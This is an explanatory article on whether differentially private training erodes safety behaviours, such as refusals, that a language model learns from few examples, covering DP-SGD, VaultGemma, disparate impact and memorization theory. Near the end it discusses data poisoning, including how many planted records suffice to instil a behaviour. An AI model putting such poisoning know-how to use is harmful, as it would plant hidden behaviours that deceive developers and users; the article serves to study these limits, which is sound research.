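# Does differentially private training erase safety behaviors learned from rare examples?

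## What is differentially private training, and why might it affect safety?

Differentially private training limits how much any single training example can change the resulting machine-learning model. Developers use it when their data contain confidential information, such as medical notes, customer emails or a company's source code. It provides a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy (DP), that holds whatever an attacker already knows and covers every training example, including the most unusual ones.

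Differentially private (DP) training might weaken safety behaviors that a model learns from rare examples. A language model, a program that continues text, learns some habits from millions of examples and others from very few. Its developers may want it to decline requests for help with a nerve agent, or to follow a rule that matters only in one kind of medical emergency, and the training data may show the right behavior only a few dozen times. DP limits the influence of those examples just as it limits the influence of a few examples containing somebody's phone number. Whether safety behaviors actually rest on so few examples is an open question.

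### Why models memorize their training text

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next tokens more probable. From most text, the model gradually learns general patterns such as grammar and well-known facts. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing it, and a model with a billion parameters has plenty of capacity to do so.

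Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, added copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" to a collection of Wikipedia text, so that the copies made up 0.25% of the training samples. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on this text, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset. After full fine-tuning without DP, the model could output the whole sentence.

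Whether a secret can be extracted from a model depends largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the fine-tuned models with the words that came just before each secret. They recovered at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, two small open models. Recovering at least half from Gemma 3 1B took 50 copies of each secret.

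### What DP guarantees

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) call DP "a definition, not an algorithm" and explain it with the example of a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the smoker's insurance premiums go up. This may well harm him, but DP allows it because it would have happened whether or not his record was in the study. DP rules out results that depend noticeably on his record being there. A model trained with DP can therefore still learn patterns that many records share, but the worry is that some safety behaviors appear in too few records to be learned this way.

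The formal version compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Call the training procedure M. It has randomness in it, so running it twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. Let S be any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that decline a certain request. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

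Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the procedure's own randomness. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

The common description of the inequality, "one record barely changes the outcome", is accurate only when ε is small. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, but it is 7.4 at ε = 2 and close to 3,000 at ε = 8.

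Suppose a model trained without a certain example declines some dangerous request 1% of the time. By the formula, adding the example at ε = 2 can raise this rate to at most about 7.4%. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so it holds for every algorithm that is differentially private at this ε. The real effect of one example may be far smaller.

All of this depends on what counts as one record, which is called the privacy unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to the field, stresses the importance of identifying this unit. It might be a stretch of text, a document, a pair of answers that an annotator compared, or all the data from one person. If one specialist wrote 400 examples about handling suicidal users, they count as 400 records when the unit is the example, and together they can change the model a good deal. When the unit is the person, all 400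 count as one record, so the limit on one record's influence applies to them combined.

Two further properties matter for safety. The first is post-processing. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the private data again. A developer can therefore prompt, compress or retrain a privately trained model without using more of the privacy budget. But if private training kept the model from learning a behavior from rare examples, prompting will not recover it, and the developer has to teach it again from another source.

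The other property is group privacy, which covers several records at once. Suppose D and D′ differ in k records. One can get from D to D′ by changing one record at a time, and each change costs another factor of e^ε. After k changes the factor is e^(kε), so the privacy budget for the group is kε, and the allowance δ grows to

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This guarantee is weaker, and it weakens quickly as the number of records grows. Abadi and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation when records are correlated, such as several from the same individual. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) applies the guarantee to poisoning attacks, in which someone slips k altered records into the training data. The upper limit on how strongly examples can instill a behavior rises with the number of examples that carry it, whether they are beneficial or planted by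 an attacker.

### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to meet this definition is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) still calls it the state of the art and names Google and Meta among its users. In the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it, one training step goes like this:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters it independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
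2. Compute each example's gradient separately. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. Its length measures how hard the example pulls on the model.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. Otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
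5. Add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Ordinary training adds no noise and doesn't need to clip each example separately. Clipping ensures that no example contributes more than C to the sum, and the noise then hides each example's contribution.

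Along any given direction, the noise has a typical size of σC, however many examples are in the batch. It hardly matters when a thousand examples have gradients pointing the same way, because these can add up to 1,000C, but it matters much more for a lone example, which contributes at most C. Clipping also shrinks the gradients of unusual examples more, because a model tends to have long gradients on whatever it has not yet learned, and a gradient of length 20 comes out no longer than one of length 1. Both effects help explain why private training reduces accuracy more on rare groups than on common ones.

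Each training step uses the data again and so uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε of all the steps, which quickly gives a uselessly large total. Abadi and colleagues found a much tighter method, under which the total grows roughly as qε√T, where q is the fraction of the data in each batch, T is the number of steps, and ε is the budget of a single step before accounting for sampling. With 1% of the data in each batch, a noise multiplier of 4, a δ of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their method bounds the total ε at about 1.26. The best earlier method gave a bound of 9.34 for the same run.

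Because of the square root, the noise needed in each step grows more slowly than the number of steps. But training for four times as many steps at the same final ε still requires about twice as much noise in each. This makes it harder under DP than in ordinary training to keep going until the model learns the rare cases.

Noor and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately. With clipping alone, the number of copies needed to recover half of the secrets rose from 10 to 50 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2, and stayed at 50 for Gemma 3. When they added noise for a privacy budget of ε = 5, they recovered no secrets from any model, even those with 50 copies.

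That result goes well beyond the formal guarantee. For 50 copies at ε = 5, the group privacy factor is e^250, which is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out, yet the memorization disappeared. Du and colleagues likewise found that even a fairly loose privacy budget cut leakage substantially. Predictions based only on the definition will therefore probably overestimate how many lessons survive private training. However, an exact phone number is about the hardest thing to learn from 50 examples. Fifty varied examples of declining to help with poisons share a pattern that the model may already have partly learned.

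### How developers train safety behaviors

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches a model to continue text from the web, books and code. A model at this stage may continue a question about explosives with an answer or with more questions. Developers then usually train it in two further stages.

The first uses demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with good answers, including refusals, and train the model to produce similar answers. The second uses preferences. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) describes its older form, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version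 trained on demonstrations.

*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that developers include training pairs of one harmless and one harmful answer, from which the model learns to refuse malicious instructions while still complying with benign ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. If a language model has been trained perfectly against a reward with the drift penalty, one can work backwards from its probabilities to the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the preferences can train the language model directly, through this loss:

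loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before preference training began. The loss subtracts the rejected answer's gain in probability since then from the preferred answer's gain, and penalizes the model when the difference is small or negative. β sets how much a given shift in probability counts, and the sigmoid maps the scaled difference to a value between 0 and 1.

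This loss gives every pair the same weight in the gradient at the start of training. A pair's weight shrinks as the model comes to favor the right answer, but stays the same or grows if the model still gets the pair wrong. In ordinary training, this gives rare cases another chance to be learned, because they keep affecting the model after the common ones contribute little. Under DP-SGD, however, each pair's contribution to the gradient is capped at C, and the noise stays at full strength throughout training.

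### Where DP can enter

Developers can apply DP at three different points, and it may weaken safety at some but not others.

Developers can pretrain the model with DP, which limits what it learns from web text, and then run the safety stages with ordinary training, so that DP doesn't weaken the effect of any refusal example. The pretraining guarantee remains intact because DP is preserved under post-processing. Private pretraining could still harm safety indirectly, since a model that never properly learned what a certain toxin is may have trouble recognizing a request to make it.

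Developers can also make the safety training itself private, which makes sense if the preferences come from real users' conversations. This threatens rare safety behaviors most directly, because the clipping and noise affect training on the examples that teach them. Wu and colleagues built such a system and trained every stage with DP, including the reward model.

Or they can take a finished model that has already learned to refuse and fine-tune it privately on confidential data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model this way, and Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents a similar workflow for companies' proprietary data. In this case, the model learned from the refusal examples earlier and they are not in the private dataset, so the question is whether noisy updates damage the refusals it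 learned.

There is some reason to think that DP fine-tuning does little damage to what a model has already learned. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with and without DP and found no significant difference in how accurately it wrote about topics from its original pretraining. This result is about factual accuracy and may not apply to refusals. But DP could even help in this setting, because clipping also limits how far any one harmful example in the new data can shift the model.

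### VaultGemma, a privately pretrained model

The best-known case of private pretraining is VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google pretrained it privately, despite the expense, because private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorized during pretraining stays in it (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, technical report *VaultGemma*).

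VaultGemma was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the Gemma 2 series, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document. A long document spans many sequences, and the sampling could put the same document into the data as many as seven times. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate record, so its content gets only the weaker guarantee that applies to groups of records.

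The run took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. By a crude estimate, a single sequence would have entered about four batches and contributed at most 4C in total, while the noise along the same direction would have added up to something like 194C over the whole run. (This ignores changes in the learning rate and the corrections that later batches make, so only the rough proportion is meaningful.) A lesson that appears in only one sequence is therefore very unlikely to be learned. Sinha and McKenna (2025) reach the same conclusion in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, which says that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

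The results of Google's memorization test fit this. Researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate memorization, while every earlier Gemma model showed some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, thought this test was too easy because most of the samples had probably occurred only once. They used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data without DP, completed 10.9%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text, but it makes "no detectable memorization" somewhat less impressive. It is also mildly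 encouraging for safety, because if a privately trained model can memorize a passage that appears often enough, it can also learn a rule of conduct that does.

The cost in capability is large. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
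|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on isolated facts, as expected if DP mainly removes what a model would otherwise learn from only a few examples. But Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap.

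Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice the parameters. They had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of correct claims. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 2 2B scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored about the same as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though the source articles were all written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

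None of this measures refusals, because VaultGemma has had no safety training. Google filtered the pretraining data for child sexual abuse material, some personal information and unsafe content, but according to the model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, the company is providing only a pretrained model. Anyone who wants the model to decline dangerous requests has to train it to do so.

VaultGemma seems to have had no successor so far. Sinha was still presenting it in June 2026 as the proof that DP works at production scale, and in November it was the only privately pretrained model among the four that Noor and colleagues tested. Even when they fine-tuned VaultGemma without any privacy protection, they never recovered half of the planted secrets, including those with 50 copies, whereas they reached half with each of the other three models. VaultGemma may just be a weaker model that learns everything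 more slowly. But if private pretraining makes a model slower to learn rare material later, ordinary safety training after it may need more examples than usual.

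## What does private training do to rare groups, and why?

Private training usually reduces accuracy more on rare groups than on common ones, an effect called disparate impact. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to demonstrate it in neural networks, and researchers developed much of the later theory to explain their results. Their experiments show how DP-SGD affects what a model learns from only a few examples, though none of them involves refusals.

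### Faces, tweets, animals and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify photographs by gender, with and without DP, on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also trained a model to classify people by age from 60,000 faces and tested it on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin color. The DP version tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and the groups with the lowest accuracy without DP lost the most.

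The text experiment used 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English to train models to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Private training was so slow that the researchers made the task easier by marking nine tweets in ten with a special emoji that stood for the tweet's sentiment and dialect. Every model then classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly. Two private models (ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99) lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets than the ordinary model did. This is weaker evidence about dialect than it seems, because a model could do well on those tweets just by learning what two emojis meant, each of which appeared in about 450 tweets. That makes the result more relevant to safety, since it concerns a simple but rare association.

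The third dataset held 60,000 photographs of living things in eight broad classes, from 20,574 birds down to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. The exception was reptiles, which both models recognized well from relatively few photographs.

The last experiment used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends back only the changes. The server clips each participant's whole update and adds noise, so the privacy unit is the person. The model learned to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private models needed two or three times as much training to reach about the same overall accuracy as the ordinary one, just over 18%, and they used fewer different words. They did worse than the ordinary model on users with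 vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better on users with tiny vocabularies, whose posts were very easy to predict. There was little difference on the largest vocabularies, which is hard to explain if the private models simply did worse on rare words. Overall accuracy didn't reveal these differences between users because common words account for most correct predictions. An average safety score could fail to reveal the loss of a rare refusal in the same way.

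### How clipping and noise combine

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on the 8s. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered that to 93%. The full algorithm, which uses both, scored 77% at ε = 6.23, compared with the roughly 89% expected if the two losses simply added up. Accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%.

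Gradient lengths explain why the combination is so much worse. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. In ordinary training, the 8s made up for their small number with longer gradients. Their average gradient had a length of 12 at first, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. After ten passes through the data, the length was below 1 for every digit.

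Clipping prevents this compensation. Under full DP-SGD, the average gradient length of the 8s rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. The clipping limit was 1, so the algorithm kept less than 1% of that length. Clipping also removed most of the length of the common digits' gradients, which shrank from 23 to 11, but each batch contained twelve times as many common digits as 8s. This creates a feedback loop in which the model learns the 8s slowly, their gradients stay long, and clipping keeps removing nearly all of that length.

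Clipping makes noise a much bigger problem for the rare digit. Two or three clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, while the noise along any one direction has a typical size of 0.8. The gradients of a common digit can add up to a length of 28, with the same noise. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added noise without clipping, the gradients of the 8s had lengths over 20, large enough to stand out from the noise.

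Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, put both effects into one formula. Suppose group k has b examples in a batch, with gradients g₁ to g_b. The expected distance between the group's true average gradient and the private version is at most

(1/b) · C/ε + (1/b) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

C is the clipping limit and ε is the privacy budget for a single step. The formula assumes Laplace noise, which is easier to analyze than the Gaussian noise of standard DP-SGD. The C/ε term is the noise. Its total is the same for every group, so a group with a twelfth as many examples has twelve times as much noise in its average. The sum measures how much clipping shortens the gradients. Raising C reduces the clipping error but increases the noise, so a limit that suits the common group may suit the rare group poorly. Xu and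 colleagues therefore propose a separate limit for each group.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried to close the gap by changing the training settings. At every privacy budget they tested, the private model was at least 20 points less accurate on the 8s than on the common digit, compared with under 3 points for the ordinary model. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget. Longer training also used more of the budget, and accuracy leveled off below the ordinary model's. When they left only 50 examples of the digit 8 in the data, the private model could not learn it at any ε below 10.

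### When the larger group loses more

Xu and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and also trained models to predict people's income from two census datasets, the American Adult dataset and a Dutch one. They kept both census datasets at their original group sizes.

| Dataset and budget | Group | Training examples | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Private accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
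| MNIST, ε = 6.55 | Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, ε = 6.55 | Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9 | 24.9 | 68.1 |
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

The rare digit lost far more accuracy than the common one, as expected. But in the Adult data, men lost more than women, although there were twice as many men. In the Dutch data, which had almost equal numbers of men and women, men lost three times as much as women. Men had also started with higher accuracy, so the larger loss did not always fall on the smaller group or the one with lower initial accuracy.

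In all three datasets, the group with the longer gradients lost more. A group can have long gradients because it has few examples or because its pattern is complicated. If this carries over to language models, counting the examples behind a safety behavior will not be enough to predict whether it survives private training. Private training could damage a common but subtle skill, such as judging borderline medical questions, more than a rare but simple rule.

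The two experiments on digits also differ in the size of the effect. Xu and colleagues copied the earlier setup and used nearly the same privacy budget, yet their private model recognized 25% of the 8s, compared with 77% for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal, and neither number is a good guide to what would happen in another model.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorization

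A better algorithm might avoid some of these losses, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some loss is unavoidable for any algorithm that cannot memorize single examples.

For a program that labels photographs, the class "bird" is a mixture of many kinds of picture, such as gulls in flight, owls at dusk or a kingfisher half hidden by leaves. A few kinds are very common and many are rare, but together the rare kinds make up a good share of all pictures. Data with this pattern has a long tail.

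Suppose a developer collects n pictures. Some kinds will turn up exactly once, and the program may be unable to work out the right label for such a picture from the others. If that kind makes up about 1/n of all pictures, it will probably come up again, and memorizing the label lowers the future error rate by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. The two cases look identical in the data because each is a single picture, so the program has to memorize the useless labels too in order to get the useful ones right.

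Feldman defines memorization as the difference that an example makes to its own label: the probability that the model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. He then proves, for a simplified setting, that

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of one-of-a-kind examples that the model gets wrong)

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

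α is the frequency of a kind, and the averages are over the possible frequencies. τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long tails, the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit these examples has about 7 percentage points more error. The lowest achievable error with ten classes is about 15%.

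Feldman also calculated how much accuracy a model loses when memorization is only partly limited, so that training on an example can raise the probability of its correct label by at most 50 percentage points. He again assumed ten classes and a Zipf distribution.

| Kinds of example | Training examples | Lowest achievable error (%) | Error added by the limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
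| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3 | 3.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7 | 3.1 |

With a fifth of the data, the loss of accuracy more than doubles. If a dataset combines a large group and a small one that are equally varied, the small group therefore loses more accuracy under the same privacy limit. A group also loses more if it contains more distinct kinds of examples, even when it isn't small.

In a ten-class problem, a model with no information about an example guesses its label with probability 0.1. Under DP at ε ≈ 1.8, training on the example can multiply that probability by at most e^1.8, or about 6, which raises it to about 0.6. At ε ≈ 2.3 the factor reaches 10, so the probability could reach 1 and the theorem no longer rules out complete memorization of a single example. The digit experiments used values of ε well above 2.3, so the DP guarantee alone cannot explain what happened to the 8s. DP-SGD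 lost more than the guarantee required, as it did with the phone numbers that Noor and colleagues planted. In principle, a better private algorithm could do less damage at the same ε.

The argument also assumes that the model cannot infer the right label from other examples. A rare request for a poison recipe may not fit this assumption, because it resembles many other requests the model has learned to decline. A norm that reverses the usual rule in edge cases fits much better.

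Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for memorized examples in real image collections. Some of those they found were mislabeled, and others were correctly labeled but unusual. Removing the memorized examples from the training data lowered accuracy significantly. They also found pairs of unusual pictures, one in the training data and one in the test data, where the model labeled the test picture correctly only if it had trained on the other.

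### Theories of DP-SGD on rare patterns

Feldman's theorem does not depend on how the algorithm works. Two papers from 2026 instead analyze how DP-SGD trains a small two-layer neural network. In both, each image consists of one patch with a feature that identifies its class and one patch of noise.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper limit on the error for each group (strictly, on its test loss). One part of it fades as training goes on, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The part due to privacy is proportional to

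m / (Λ · γ · F)

where m is the number of neurons per class and γ is the group's share of the data. F is the strength of the group's identifying feature divided by the size of the DP noise, and Λ is a clipping factor that is smaller for groups with longer gradients. Halving a group's share of the data doubles this term, and so does halving F. The term doesn't fade with more training, because at a fixed ε more steps require more noise. Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected error, whose privacy term also rises as a group's share falls.

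Their theory fits the earlier result for reptiles, since a small class with a strong feature can do well. To test the role of feature strength, they shrank the objects in images by padding the edges. When padding reached 75%, a private model's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on handwritten digits and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is fairly weak support, because small objects are harder for any model to recognize.

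Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, let the noise patch carry irregular details that also differ between classes. A network can then label an image correctly by learning the shared feature or by memorizing these details, and labeling unusual images depends more on the details. In their analysis, clipping slows this memorization and noise disrupts it, and the upper limit on error rises faster for unusual images than for images in general. With enough noise, training on more unusual examples stops lowering that limit. This would be a problem for a developer who hopes to fix a gap in safety by collecting more unusual cases. But the analysis compares only upper limits, and the true errors could be well below them.

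The experiments are consistent with this. On artificial data at ε = 8, private models were nearly as accurate as possible when the shared feature was strong, but did poorly when it was weak, no matter how informative the details were. On real digits and photographs, ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while private models were clearly worse on the unusual ones. By this account, refusals that share a strong feature should survive private training better than unrelated exceptions.

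### Can better training close the gap?

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) offer the strongest evidence against these findings in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They suspect that earlier work found large gaps because its private models were not very accurate.

They pretrained an image network on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD to find signs of disease in chest X-rays. They used far larger batches than usual, tuned the noise multiplier carefully, and averaged the parameters during training. They also chose a network that works without batch normalization, a common component that is incompatible with DP-SGD because it mixes information between examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had trained their species classifier with batches of 32 and a single full run because their hardware allowed little more.

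Berrada and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On a collection of 224,000 X-rays, the private model scored 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without privacy. On a larger collection of 377,000, the private model scored 79.5% and the non-private one 81.1%. Even with stricter privacy, at ε = 1, the private models scored 86.3% on the first collection and 76.4% on the second.

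They then compared patients by age, sex, race and combinations of these, averaging over 20 training runs. The gaps between a group and the whole population were no larger on average with DP than without it. This was true of both small and large groups, though results for the small ones varied more. They found the same with models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier studies, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

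This is good evidence that private training doesn't have to harm small demographic groups. It is weaker evidence about lessons learned from rare examples, because a collapsed lung looks much the same in a patient of 30 as in one of 70. What the model learns from other patients can therefore help it diagnose those in a small group. In the digit experiments, there was no larger group of similar images from which the model could learn to recognize 8s. Berrada and colleagues also warn that a group may need some minimum size before its results match those of ordinary training.

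Xu and Chen later examined the pretraining part of this recipe. In their theory, pretraining helps less the more the private data differ from the public data, and with a large enough difference it can be worse than starting from scratch. They tested this by pretraining on upright images and fine-tuning privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%. These are overall accuracies, so we can't tell whether rare groups lost more. Rotation would probably also hurt a model fine-tuned without privacy. Berrada and colleagues, however, got good results on X-rays, even though X-rays look nothing like the photographs they used for pretraining.

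### Stereotypes in private language models

Research on private language models has mostly measured stereotypes rather than accuracy on rare groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Srivastava and colleagues found that private fine-tuning can make a model's output more stereotyped because examples that go against the stereotype lose influence, as the work on rare groups would predict. Islam and colleagues found that DP-SGD can change the stereotyped associations that text classifiers learn.

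Tenorio and colleagues tested VaultGemma against Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. One type of test used pairs of matching sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
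| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (nine kinds of bias) | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar does not settle | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar settles | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes in every test except the last, where the three models were almost equal. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakened the model's associations between groups and stereotypes. That is plausible, but VaultGemma may instead have learned less of everything. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the model that was better at preferring meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones, or scored higher on the equivalent measure, also showed stronger stereotypes.

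The advantage was much less consistent when the models wrote their own text. On prompts drawn from Wikipedia, the average gap between men and women in regard (how favorably a text portrays a group) was 0.8 points for VaultGemma, 5.4 for Gemma 3 and 4.0 for Gemma 2. But on a set of template prompts, the gap in positive and negative sentiment was 2.2 points for VaultGemma and only 0.4 for each of the others, although VaultGemma produced the least toxic text on those templates.

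Two other types of test showed almost nothing about DP. When the models had to predict income, reoffending or credit risk from descriptions of people, their accuracy was often close to chance, and on the income data the choice of examples in the prompt affected fairness more than the choice of model did. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, VaultGemma did about as well as random guessing even when the text stated the answer, choosing correctly 31% to 36% of the time compared with 33% for guessing. These nearly neutral bias scores therefore don't show that it is unbiased. None of the three models had been trained to follow instructions.

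## How many examples does a behavior need to survive private training?

The privacy guarantee alone would allow a model to learn a behavior from about five examples at ε = 1 and from one at ε = 8, but DP-SGD needs far more. In the most informative experiment so far, 67 examples were enough to plant a behavior in a language model without DP. With DP, even 673 examples produced the behavior in only about half of the tests.

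### What the guarantee rules out

Suppose a model trained without k particular examples declines a certain request 1% of the time, averaged over the randomness in both training and answering. Under pure DP (δ = 0), adding the k examples can multiply this rate by at most e^(kε).

| Examples (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | no useful limit |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% | no useful limit | no useful limit |
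| 5 | 1.6% | no useful limit | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 30 | 20% | no useful limit | no useful limit | no useful limit |

"No useful limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. Applying the same inequality to the chance of *not* declining limits the rate of declining to below 100%, but for five examples at ε = 1 that limit is still 99.3%.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this reasoning to find the minimum number of records that an attacker has to alter. They give the attacker a cost, a number that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. To divide the expected cost by τ, the attacker must alter at least

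k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records. The arithmetic is the same for a developer with good intentions. Let the cost be the chance that the model complies with a dangerous request. Cutting it from 99% to 1% means τ = 99, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so the developer needs at least 46 examples at ε = 0.1, five at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8.

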